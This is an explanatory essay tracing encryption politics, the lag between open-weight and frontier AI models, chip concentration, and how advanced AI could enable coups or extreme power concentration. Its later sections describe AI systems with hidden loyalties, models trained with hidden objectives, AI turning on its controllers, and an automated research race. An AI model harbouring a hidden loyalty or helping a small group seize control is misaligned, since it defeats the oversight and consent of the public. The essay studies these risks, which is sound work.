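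RSA is slow, so programs usually use it only to send a one-time key for a faster cipher. Each extra bit in that key doubles the number of possibilities an attacker must try. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need 2⁸⁸ seconds, or about ten billion billion years, to try every 128-bit key. An agency with a thousand times the money could buy a thousand such machines, but the user can cancel this advantage by adding ten bits, which takes almost no extra computation. Schneier argues that technology helps the powerful more because they have more power to magnify, but that power hardly helps them guess keys.

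### PGP, the Clipper chip and the export rules

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let people encrypt email this way. Copies soon appeared abroad. American law treated strong encryption as a munition that required an export licence, so federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, because the government was reluctant to restrict the export of books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

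The Clinton administration also tried to supply an alternative, the Clipper chip, which it announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls with a method that the National Security Agency had designed. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that identified the chip to investigators. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge this block, because the check on it had only 65,536 possible values. Forging it would have let the user keep the chip's strong encryption without giving the government access. Few people outside government bought phones with the chip, since anyone who wanted privacy could use something else, and foreign customers had no reason to give American agencies their keys.

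The export rules lasted a little longer. They generally limited software for foreign customers to 40-bit keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke such a key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, attributes the controls' failure to the portability of code and the growth of internet trade. American companies were also losing foreign business to competitors who could sell stronger products. British machine makers had complained of similar losses under export bans in the 1840s. In January 2000 the government let companies export products with keys of any length to most customers after a single review.

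### What governments have sought since

End-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company carrying a message from reading it, reached more than a billion people when WhatsApp finished introducing it in 2016. Most did not have to learn anything or change a setting. This partly answers Schneier's worry about people without technical skill, although it also left them dependent on a few large companies.

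Governments have therefore mostly put pressure on the companies. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but withdrew when it found another way in. Australia passed a law in 2018 that lets the government require technical help from companies. In early 2025, according to press reports, Britain secretly ordered Apple to give investigators access to encrypted backups, and Apple stopped offering its most secure backups to new British users. American officials said in August that Britain had backed down, but reports in October described a new order covering only British users. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities compel messaging services to look for images of child abuse, which critics said would mean scanning private messages before they were encrypted. The member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning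 from their position in November 2025, then began negotiating with the European Parliament.

Police have a serious case for access to encrypted messages, since encryption protects criminals too. The usual objection is that nobody can build a means of access that only the police can use. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several American phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

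Police can also get round encryption without breaking it. In 2020 French police put spying software on the phones of customers of EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and read their messages before they were encrypted. European police forces made more than 6,000 arrests as a result. Governments have used commercial spyware to do the same to journalists and dissidents. But such attacks must target particular devices, which makes it harder to watch a whole population. Even so, encryption usually does not hide who is talking to whom.

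### Why protest tools were easier to overtake

Sandberg finds that bans tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply and out of sight, and tend to work when it needs large, visible infrastructure. Encryption software can be developed cheaply and privately, while a social network needs the infrastructure. A complete copy of PGP fitted on a floppy disk and worked equally well in any country, and two people with copies could use it without anyone else. A copy of Facebook's code would be useless to protesters without the servers and, above all, the other users. Protesters had to organise on a service people already used, where the owner could remove their posts and the government could often threaten the owner.

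Encryption helps protesters plan in secret among themselves, but it does not help them recruit, because recruiting requires attracting attention. An organiser who wants ten thousand strangers in a square must tell them where and when to come, and the police can read the announcement. If the organiser encrypts it and sends it only to trusted friends, the police may miss it, but so will most of the strangers.

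Governments that cannot read encrypted messages can still cut off the network that carries them. In January 2011 Egypt's government shut down almost all internet access for about five days. The protests grew anyway, and President Mubarak resigned in February, so a shutdown can come too late. Shutdowns also stop banks and businesses from working, which makes governments reluctant to prolong them. Russia has tried a more selective method. In August 2025 it restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September it required sellers to install Max, a state-backed messaging service, on new phones. If most Russians can be persuaded to switch to Max, the authorities do not need to break WhatsApp's encryption.

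## How fast frontier AI spreads, and what does not spread with it

The most capable AI models, known as frontier models, spread less easily than a program like PGP but more easily than a social network. A model is mainly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that its developer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, but running them takes a lot of specialised hardware. Most frontier models are closed, meaning customers send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights. Some developers, many of them Chinese, let anyone download the weights, and researchers use these open-weight models to measure how fast capabilities spread.

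### How far open-weight models trail

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and measured the lag from the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that model.

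The result depends a good deal on when an open model counts as having caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. They treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5. The margins of error are several points wide, so this method would probably count Kimi as having caught up. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

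Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked only at hacking. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, the easiest of which a technically minded beginner could do and the hardest of which usually take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier.

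The higher figure comes from a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders, and AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models.

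The lag has continued to vary since then. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the overall lag on 3 December using a different index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag is shortest on the day of a release and then grows until a better open model appears, so announcements of new models tend to make it look shorter than it usually is.

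News reports that autumn disagreed even about whether the gap was narrowing or widening. In November, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* described it as narrowing, partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months, but gave no source for the figure.

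### Problems with the tests

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months would be closer to eight. But people who run private tests often access open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions and make the gap look too large.

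Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to comparing models from different years on a single set of tests, because every test is a product of its era. For example, once open and closed models both get nearly every question right, a test shows no gap even if a large one remains on harder work. They still think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

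On 1 September, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's widely quoted index, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In November the firm rebuilt the index so that developers could not train on most of it. Late that month, the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the new version and the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Closed models had improved since September and the scale had changed, so it isn't clear how much of the 18-point gap already existed in September but didn't show up on the old tests.

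### How followers catch up

Followers learn a good deal from published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper. Leading companies have since become more secretive, but competitors can still learn from a product that an idea works, even if nobody explains how. In September 2024 OpenAI showed with its o1 model that training a model to reason at length before answering greatly improved its mathematics, but it did not publish the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the following January, with a paper describing how to get similar results. Raschka puts R1's lag behind o1 at 130 days.

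Staff also carry knowledge with them, as Samuel Slater did when he emigrated. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Meta hired several OpenAI researchers in 2025 by offering them very large pay packages. California, where many of these companies have offices, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1, using about 800,000 examples to improve much smaller models. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation, and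 that American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning to make distillation harder.

Distillation can begin only when the stronger model is available to outsiders, and it works poorly for anything that model refuses to do. This may be why open models lag further in hacking than in general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, and suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

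Falling prices help people who only want to use a model. AISI compared two models of similar ability on short hacking tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, it calculated that each task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later.

A rival government might steal a model's weights. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state. A thief with the weights would need only enough chips to run the model, whereas the Soviets still had to build factories after Klaus Fuchs described the bomb to them.

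These channels give people different degrees of control. Someone who downloads a model has a copy that the developer cannot withdraw, but usually cannot train a similar model themselves. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the accepted definition of open-source AI requires.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

All the lags above run from one public release to another, but a company can use a model before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its own staff had the model about seven months before customers did. Suppose an open model appears *L* months after a comparable closed one, the closed model's developer had already used its model privately for *h* months, and the open model's developer had used its own for *k* months. The leader's real advantage is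 then

L + h − k.

If *L* is four, *h* is three and *k* is one, the advantage is six months. Outsiders seldom know *h* or *k*.

Companies also restrict some capabilities to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it was good at hacking, and let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September but reserved its advanced hacking functions for approved users. Everyone else had to wait for somebody to build an equivalent.

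An open model may have caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested Z.ai's open model, GLM-5.3, on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. GLM-5.3 built a complete, working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that simple techniques could get round GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release was dangerous, so it had reason to stress these results. Barry's longer estimate for the same model suggests that GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview in every kind of hacking.

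Discoveries made with an unreleased model can remain secret even longer. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the American government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or when they made the discoveries. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the National Security Agency had urged a faster move to new encryption three days before the statement, after private warnings from AI companies.

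The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect the replacement standards designed to resist quantum computers. American agencies said recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Anthropic had published a different result on 30 November, a theoretical way to solve some of the mathematical problems behind two of the replacement standards, but it could not turn this into a practical attack. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* quotes a computer scientist who saw little reason to have kept the result secret for so long.

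Money hardly helps an attacker guess keys, but it may help a great deal if it pays for a model that finds a flaw in the mathematics, because the attacker then no longer has to guess. Two companies and one government knew of these flaws for an unknown period when almost nobody else did. That lead may not last long, because two competing companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too. However, they have not said whether they found the same ones.

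### The arithmetic of a fixed lag

A lag of four months matters more when capability is growing quickly. Suppose that capability doubles every *D* months, so that the leader has

C(t) = C₀ · 2^(t/D)

in month *t*, where *C₀* is its capability at the start. A follower that is *L* months behind has what the leader had in month *t* − *L*. Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

C(t) / C(t − L) = 2^(L/D).

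If the follower is four months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.5 when capability doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 2 when it doubles every four. As with Kokotajlo's two cars on the ramp, faster growth widens the gap even though the lag in time stays the same.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
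| 4 months | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Mozilla did a similar calculation with data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete about half the time. A task's length is the number of hours a skilled person would need to do it. Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the length of task closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. When the best closed model can do twelve-hour tasks, the best open one can do tasks of about seven hours.

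The formula is only an illustration because capability has no natural unit. A model that can do tasks twice as long does not give its owner twice the power. The extra length can be useless for some purposes and decisive for others, as when only the more capable model can break into a system. The formula also assumes that both sides improve at the same steady rate, but in Mozilla's own estimates open models improve faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, which seems unlikely while the followers learn so much from the leaders. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would make the formula err in the other direction by shrinking *D*.

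A factor of two would also rarely be enough to rule anyone. Four months is shorter than most conversion times in the earlier cases, such as the two and a half years Kitchener needed in Sudan. Exceptions include German radio, which Hitler turned to his own use within weeks. Whoever had a four-month lead in hacking could use it just as quickly, since the target computers are already connected.

### Chips, data centres and power

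Two organisations with identical models are not equal if one has far more computers. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. If each takes up one byte, the model needs 1,100 gigabytes of memory before it does any work. Nvidia's Rubin R200 chip holds 288 gigabytes, so it takes four of them to hold one copy. Suppose that each copy does the work of one analyst. A campaign group with eight chips then has two analysts, while a company with 100,000 chips has 25,000, and publishing the weights does nothing to close that gap. (In practice one copy can serve many users at once, but this multiplies both sides.)

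Followers need much less computing power to match an old model than leaders needed to build it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly above xAI's Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index about six months after Grok 4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and training Grok took 5 × 10²⁶, about 86 times as many. Epoch AI considers the Grok figure speculative, but the difference is large even if that figure is several times too high. A shortage of chips is therefore a bigger obstacle to overtaking the leader, or to running many copies of a model, than to staying half a year behind.

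A few owners control most of the computing power in AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in the systems it studied rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About three-quarters of that computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, had cost an estimated $7 billion, and needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. The study covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and companies have since built much larger sites.

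Few companies can supply such a site. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones. The United States can therefore restrict other countries' access to these chips, much as the Brussels Act restricted rifles, but it has far fewer sellers to watch. It has limited exports of the best chips to China since 2022.

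Chinese companies responded partly by renting computers elsewhere in Asia, until the American government tightened the rules on this too in 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases as a result. Z.ai did not own the chips it used, so its access depended on other people's permission. China also makes its own chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. It has half as much memory and moves data to and from that memory at about a fifth of the speed. Replacing one Rubin would take 25 Huawei chips measured by operations per second, but only two measured by memory capacity. The right figure depends on the work, and real systems seldom reach their advertised speeds.

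Some of the people who have gained most from technology companies have also warned about this concentration. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI companies themselves might misuse their position, because they control large data centres, have the most expertise, and are in daily contact with a great many people. He also worried about the concentration of wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American output in his day, equivalent to around $600 billion now. Amodei pointed out that the richest person alive already had more than that, before most of AI's economic effect had been felt. This was an awkward warning for the head of an AI company to give, but he also favours keeping advanced chips from China, which would protect American companies, including his own, from some of their competitors.

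In his annual letter that month, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates was more concerned about the technology spreading. He feared that a small group might use open-source AI tools to design a biological weapon. He also argued that AI would let people produce more with less labour, which could in principle benefit everyone, but that job losses were a serious risk governments would have to manage. The people who own the machines have often kept such gains for a long time, as the medieval abbots and early mill owners did.

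### Does slow adoption protect people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will change society gradually. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and learning to work differently, which people and organisations do slowly. Faster invention does little to speed up that learning. Factory owners, for instance, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity. They gained little from replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor, and the savings came only after they redesigned whole buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers.

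Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but using it took up between 0.5 and 3.5% of working hours. This resembles Comin and Mestieri's finding that a technology can reach a country long before people there use it much.

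Adoption in some trades has been faster than this suggests. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year by August 2026, much of it from coding and similar work. Programmers can easily test a model's output and undo a mistake, but doctors often cannot. This can fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since they expected adoption to vary with how serious errors are, but the average pace looks less slow than it did in 2025.

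A would-be dominator may face fewer of these obstacles than a hospital does. Suppose a police force uses AI to look for 1,000 activists in a city of a million people. The system flags 90% of the activists but also 5% of everyone else, so its list contains 900 activists and 49,950 people who have done nothing. A hospital with a test that inaccurate would have to follow it with a better one before treating anybody, but a police force willing to frighten innocent people can question everyone on the list. The police also don't need the consent of the people they watch. Chinese police forces were quick to buy facial recognition software after unrest.

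A ruler would probably be slow to adopt AI for governing a whole country. Armies and ministries are large bureaucracies with old equipment and slow purchasing procedures, and their officials have jobs to protect. A ruler who used unreliable software to command troops would also put himself at serious risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organizations adopt AI slowly therefore applies to him about as well as to a company, and the delay gives his opponents some time.

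Slowing both sides by the same proportion can favour the one that was already faster. If a government needs one year to introduce a new kind of surveillance and its citizens need three to adopt a defence, the citizens are exposed for two years. If slow institutions double both times, the citizens are exposed for four years.

Encryption is a current example of slow defence. An attacker who knows a weakness can use it immediately, but defenders have to replace software and sometimes hardware in every system that relies on the old method. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to spend several years on this replacement and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many hospitals, banks and town councils have fewer engineers and will probably take longer. According to CBS News, the National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Intelligence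 agencies have the storage and cable access to do this, which most other people lack. A new cipher will protect what people send after they adopt it, but not messages an agency has already recorded.

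## AI as a means to seize or keep political control

A ruler who wants to use AI against his own people has to work through an army and a civil service. Both adopt new methods slowly, and their members can refuse his orders. Some researchers fear that AI will eventually do so much of their work that their refusal no longer matters.

### Why rulers need supporters

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two other political scientists set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in who rules. The *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power. This coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

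Suppose a ruler has 500 gold coins. He can divide them among his coalition or spend them on a road worth 5 coins to every inhabitant. If the coalition has 10 members, each prefers a share of 50 coins. If it has 1,000, a share is only half a coin, so they all prefer the road. The ruler may be equally selfish in both cases, but he serves the public only in the second.

Small coalitions also tend to be loyal. If the ruler picks his 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, a supporter who helps a challenger gives up a sure income for perhaps a 1% chance of a lasting place in the next coalition.

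Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) found that many of the book's statistical results disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy. It is also hard to count the members of a real ruler's coalition. The premise that nobody rules alone is much less controversial. In August 1991, Communist hardliners detained the Soviet president and sent tanks into Moscow, but the special forces they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

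Refusing an order stops it from being carried out only if enough people refuse. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, so the army replaced him and other commanders carried out the order. A coup can also succeed with very few participants if everyone else stays out. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites Dahomey, where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out a coup in 1981.

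### How AI could remove this dependence

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a state, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and that can control robots as well as do office work. Present systems fall well short of this. The researchers worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and they identify three ways AI would make a coup easier.

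One risk is that AI systems could be loyal to the leader of an institution. Developers can train machines to obey a ruler, who would otherwise have to earn the allegiance of soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors do not think this will happen automatically, since many people will want military systems to follow the law. They imagine a country that buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots may carry out an illegal order. AI could similarly replace civil servants who resign in protest.

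AI could help a leader seize or keep power illegally long before it replaces everyone he depends on. Suppose a president needs 400 of the army's 1,000 officers to hold the capital, and only 200 would follow an illegal order. If AI takes over 50 of those 400 posts each year, after four years he will need only the 200 who would obey. The other 800 could then no longer stop him by staying in barracks. They would have to fight him, which is much riskier.

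An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the law while secretly working for somebody else. Forethought considers this worse than ordinary spying because one compromised system could have many copies and could help build successors with the same loyalty. Researchers have already trained models to have hidden objectives, but Hadshar notes that these were basic and easy to detect. Outside auditors might also find more sophisticated ones, unless the company refused them access or had much better AI than the auditors did.

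The third is exclusive access. The most capable systems might be available only to a few executives or officials, just as some recent models have been available only to their developers' staff and selected users. Those few could then get better advice on strategy, law and propaganda than anyone trying to stop them. Others would also find it harder to detect hidden loyalties in those systems.

Selectorate theory suggests that a would-be ruler's closest allies have a good reason not to help him take power, because he could then replace even them with AI. But each ally may expect to be kept on, or fear being the only one to object.

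### How automated research might turn months into a decisive lead

Closed AI models are a few months ahead of open ones, which is little time to take over a country. That lead could become decisive if AI systems did AI research themselves and set off an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement speeds up the next.

Whether this happens depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that doubling the total research ever done on AI software doubles the software's efficiency *r* times. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so the amount of research done each month rises in step with efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

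2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down. If *r* is 1, progress is steady. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. When the first takes six months, the next two take 4.2 and 3, and after about 20 months the formula gives an infinite result, so some limit must have intervened by then.

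Now suppose that *r* is 2 and a second company follows the same path four months later. Six months after the leader starts, its software is 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's. After 16 months it is 3.6 times as efficient, and after 18½ months, 9 times, although the follower is still four months behind.

The calculation leaves out several things that would limit the leader's advantage. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time however clever the researcher is. The follower might also copy or steal the leader's discoveries. Making software nine times as efficient would not give the leader nine times as many factories.

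In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. Even if that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic would finish its research only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). At 90%, the speed-up would be tenfold, so the speed-up depends heavily on the last few tasks that people still do.

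OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. More than 20 researchers wrote in September that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

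Open-ended research has been harder to automate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

AI systems already help to build their successors, and their share of the work is rising quickly. This is a kind of feedback loop, but it is not yet evidence of an intelligence explosion, in which each round of improvement would make the next one come faster. A company's estimate of how much of the work its models lead does not measure whether this is happening.

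### Power through wealth and information

Hadshar also describes ways power could become concentrated without a coup. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated workers pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of its total output. If AI did most of this work and AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue, governments might listen more to those companies than to voters.

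In selectorate terms, voters would still belong to the winning coalition as long as elections decided who governed. Norway has earned large oil revenues since the 1970s and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxing its people. However, Norway may be a limited guide to the effects of AI, because its workers could still go on strike and its oil companies did not advise voters on whom to believe.

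A country or company might also outgrow everyone else. If a country started with half of world output and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would have about 91% of world output after ten years and 99% after twenty. Hadshar calls this route speculative and says the country would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. No country now accounts for more than a quarter of world output, and no company accounts for even 1%. Even the large American share of world manufacturing in 1945 fell as other countries recovered.

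Hadshar's third concern is that people may not understand what is happening in time to resist it. Companies and governments might hide what their systems can do, or AI might develop too fast for most people to follow. People may also come to rely on AI advisers that favour the company that built them, whether or not anyone intended this. Someone with better AI than everyone else could use it to lobby legislators individually. Hadshar considers this third route the least studied and doubts that it would be enough on its own, but it could help with the others, because soldiers and voters can refuse together only if they know what they are refusing and that others will join them.

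Political control that relied on AI might be unusually hard to end. Strikes would not hurt an economy that ran without workers, and AI systems might keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death. Hadshar is not persuaded by the hope, which Russell shared, that rulers who were certain of keeping power would have less reason to be cruel.

### Why power might stay distributed

Hadshar gives several reasons why none of this may happen. AI may be only moderately better than people at persuasion or research, and the research loop may be too weak to give anyone a lasting lead. Voters, courts, legislatures and journalists already have some power and will try to keep it. So will most of the rich and influential, who could lose everything if one small group won. Finally, a would-be dictator has to trust his AI. If he suspects that it does not reliably pursue the goals its makers intended, he may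 fear that it will turn on him.

Competition is another obstacle. When several companies are within months of one another, a company that tries to dominate faces rivals with systems nearly as good as its own and a strong interest in exposing it. But competition gives much less protection against a head of state, who can buy from all the companies.

Other states' weapons would limit any attempt to rule the world. A country far ahead in AI would still face rivals with nuclear missiles, some on submarines, and would have to be very confident of stopping nearly all of them. But its rivals' missiles would not protect its own citizens if their president seized power.

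Physical bottlenecks would slow everyone down. A model can be copied in minutes, but building robot soldiers requires mining materials, constructing factories and fixing faults in the first batch. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Even at that price, producing enough robots for an army would take years. Kitchener similarly had better guns than the Mahdists long before he had a railway to carry them. Surveillance and censorship require far less new equipment, so a government could use AI to keep power sooner than an outsider could use it to seize power.

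### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks they knew something about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

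On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation at 18% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). They lowered this to 11% when assuming that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. When asked separately to choose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% of the experts included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

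These figures cover more than the chance of an AI-enabled coup. The survey's definition of power centralisation included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and the outcomes it counted as catastrophic included a million deaths, the global collapse of democracy and a financial loss of more than $100 billion. An expert who expected AI to make a few companies very rich at everybody else's expense could have given a high figure without expecting anyone to seize a government.

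The experts may also have been more worried than most. Some volunteered for the survey, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The experts disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, and for power centralisation they had no past frequency on which to base their estimates. So their answers are better evidence that specialists take the risk seriously than of how large the risk is.

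### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, the companies that supply it may be able to refuse to cooperate in their place. In 2026, Anthropic tried to refuse the US Department of Defense.

The US military was using Claude by early 2025, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department that July. According to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 on using Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

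In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave the company's reasons, arguing that mass domestic surveillance would undermine democratic values and that some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely and reliably. Anthropic also said that military operations were for the military to decide and that its two exceptions concerned broad types of use rather than particular operations.

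Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the military wanted to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and said it had no interest in weapons that operated without human involvement, according to Fortune (2026). The department objected to letting a company set any terms for military decisions. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued that such decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology is a risk even if it means no harm.

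This argument is serious, because nobody elected Anthropic and a company that could overrule an army would itself hold a dangerous amount of power. But the law may not keep up with what AI makes possible, and a government has some freedom to interpret it, so a promise to do only what is lawful protects people less than an explicit ban.

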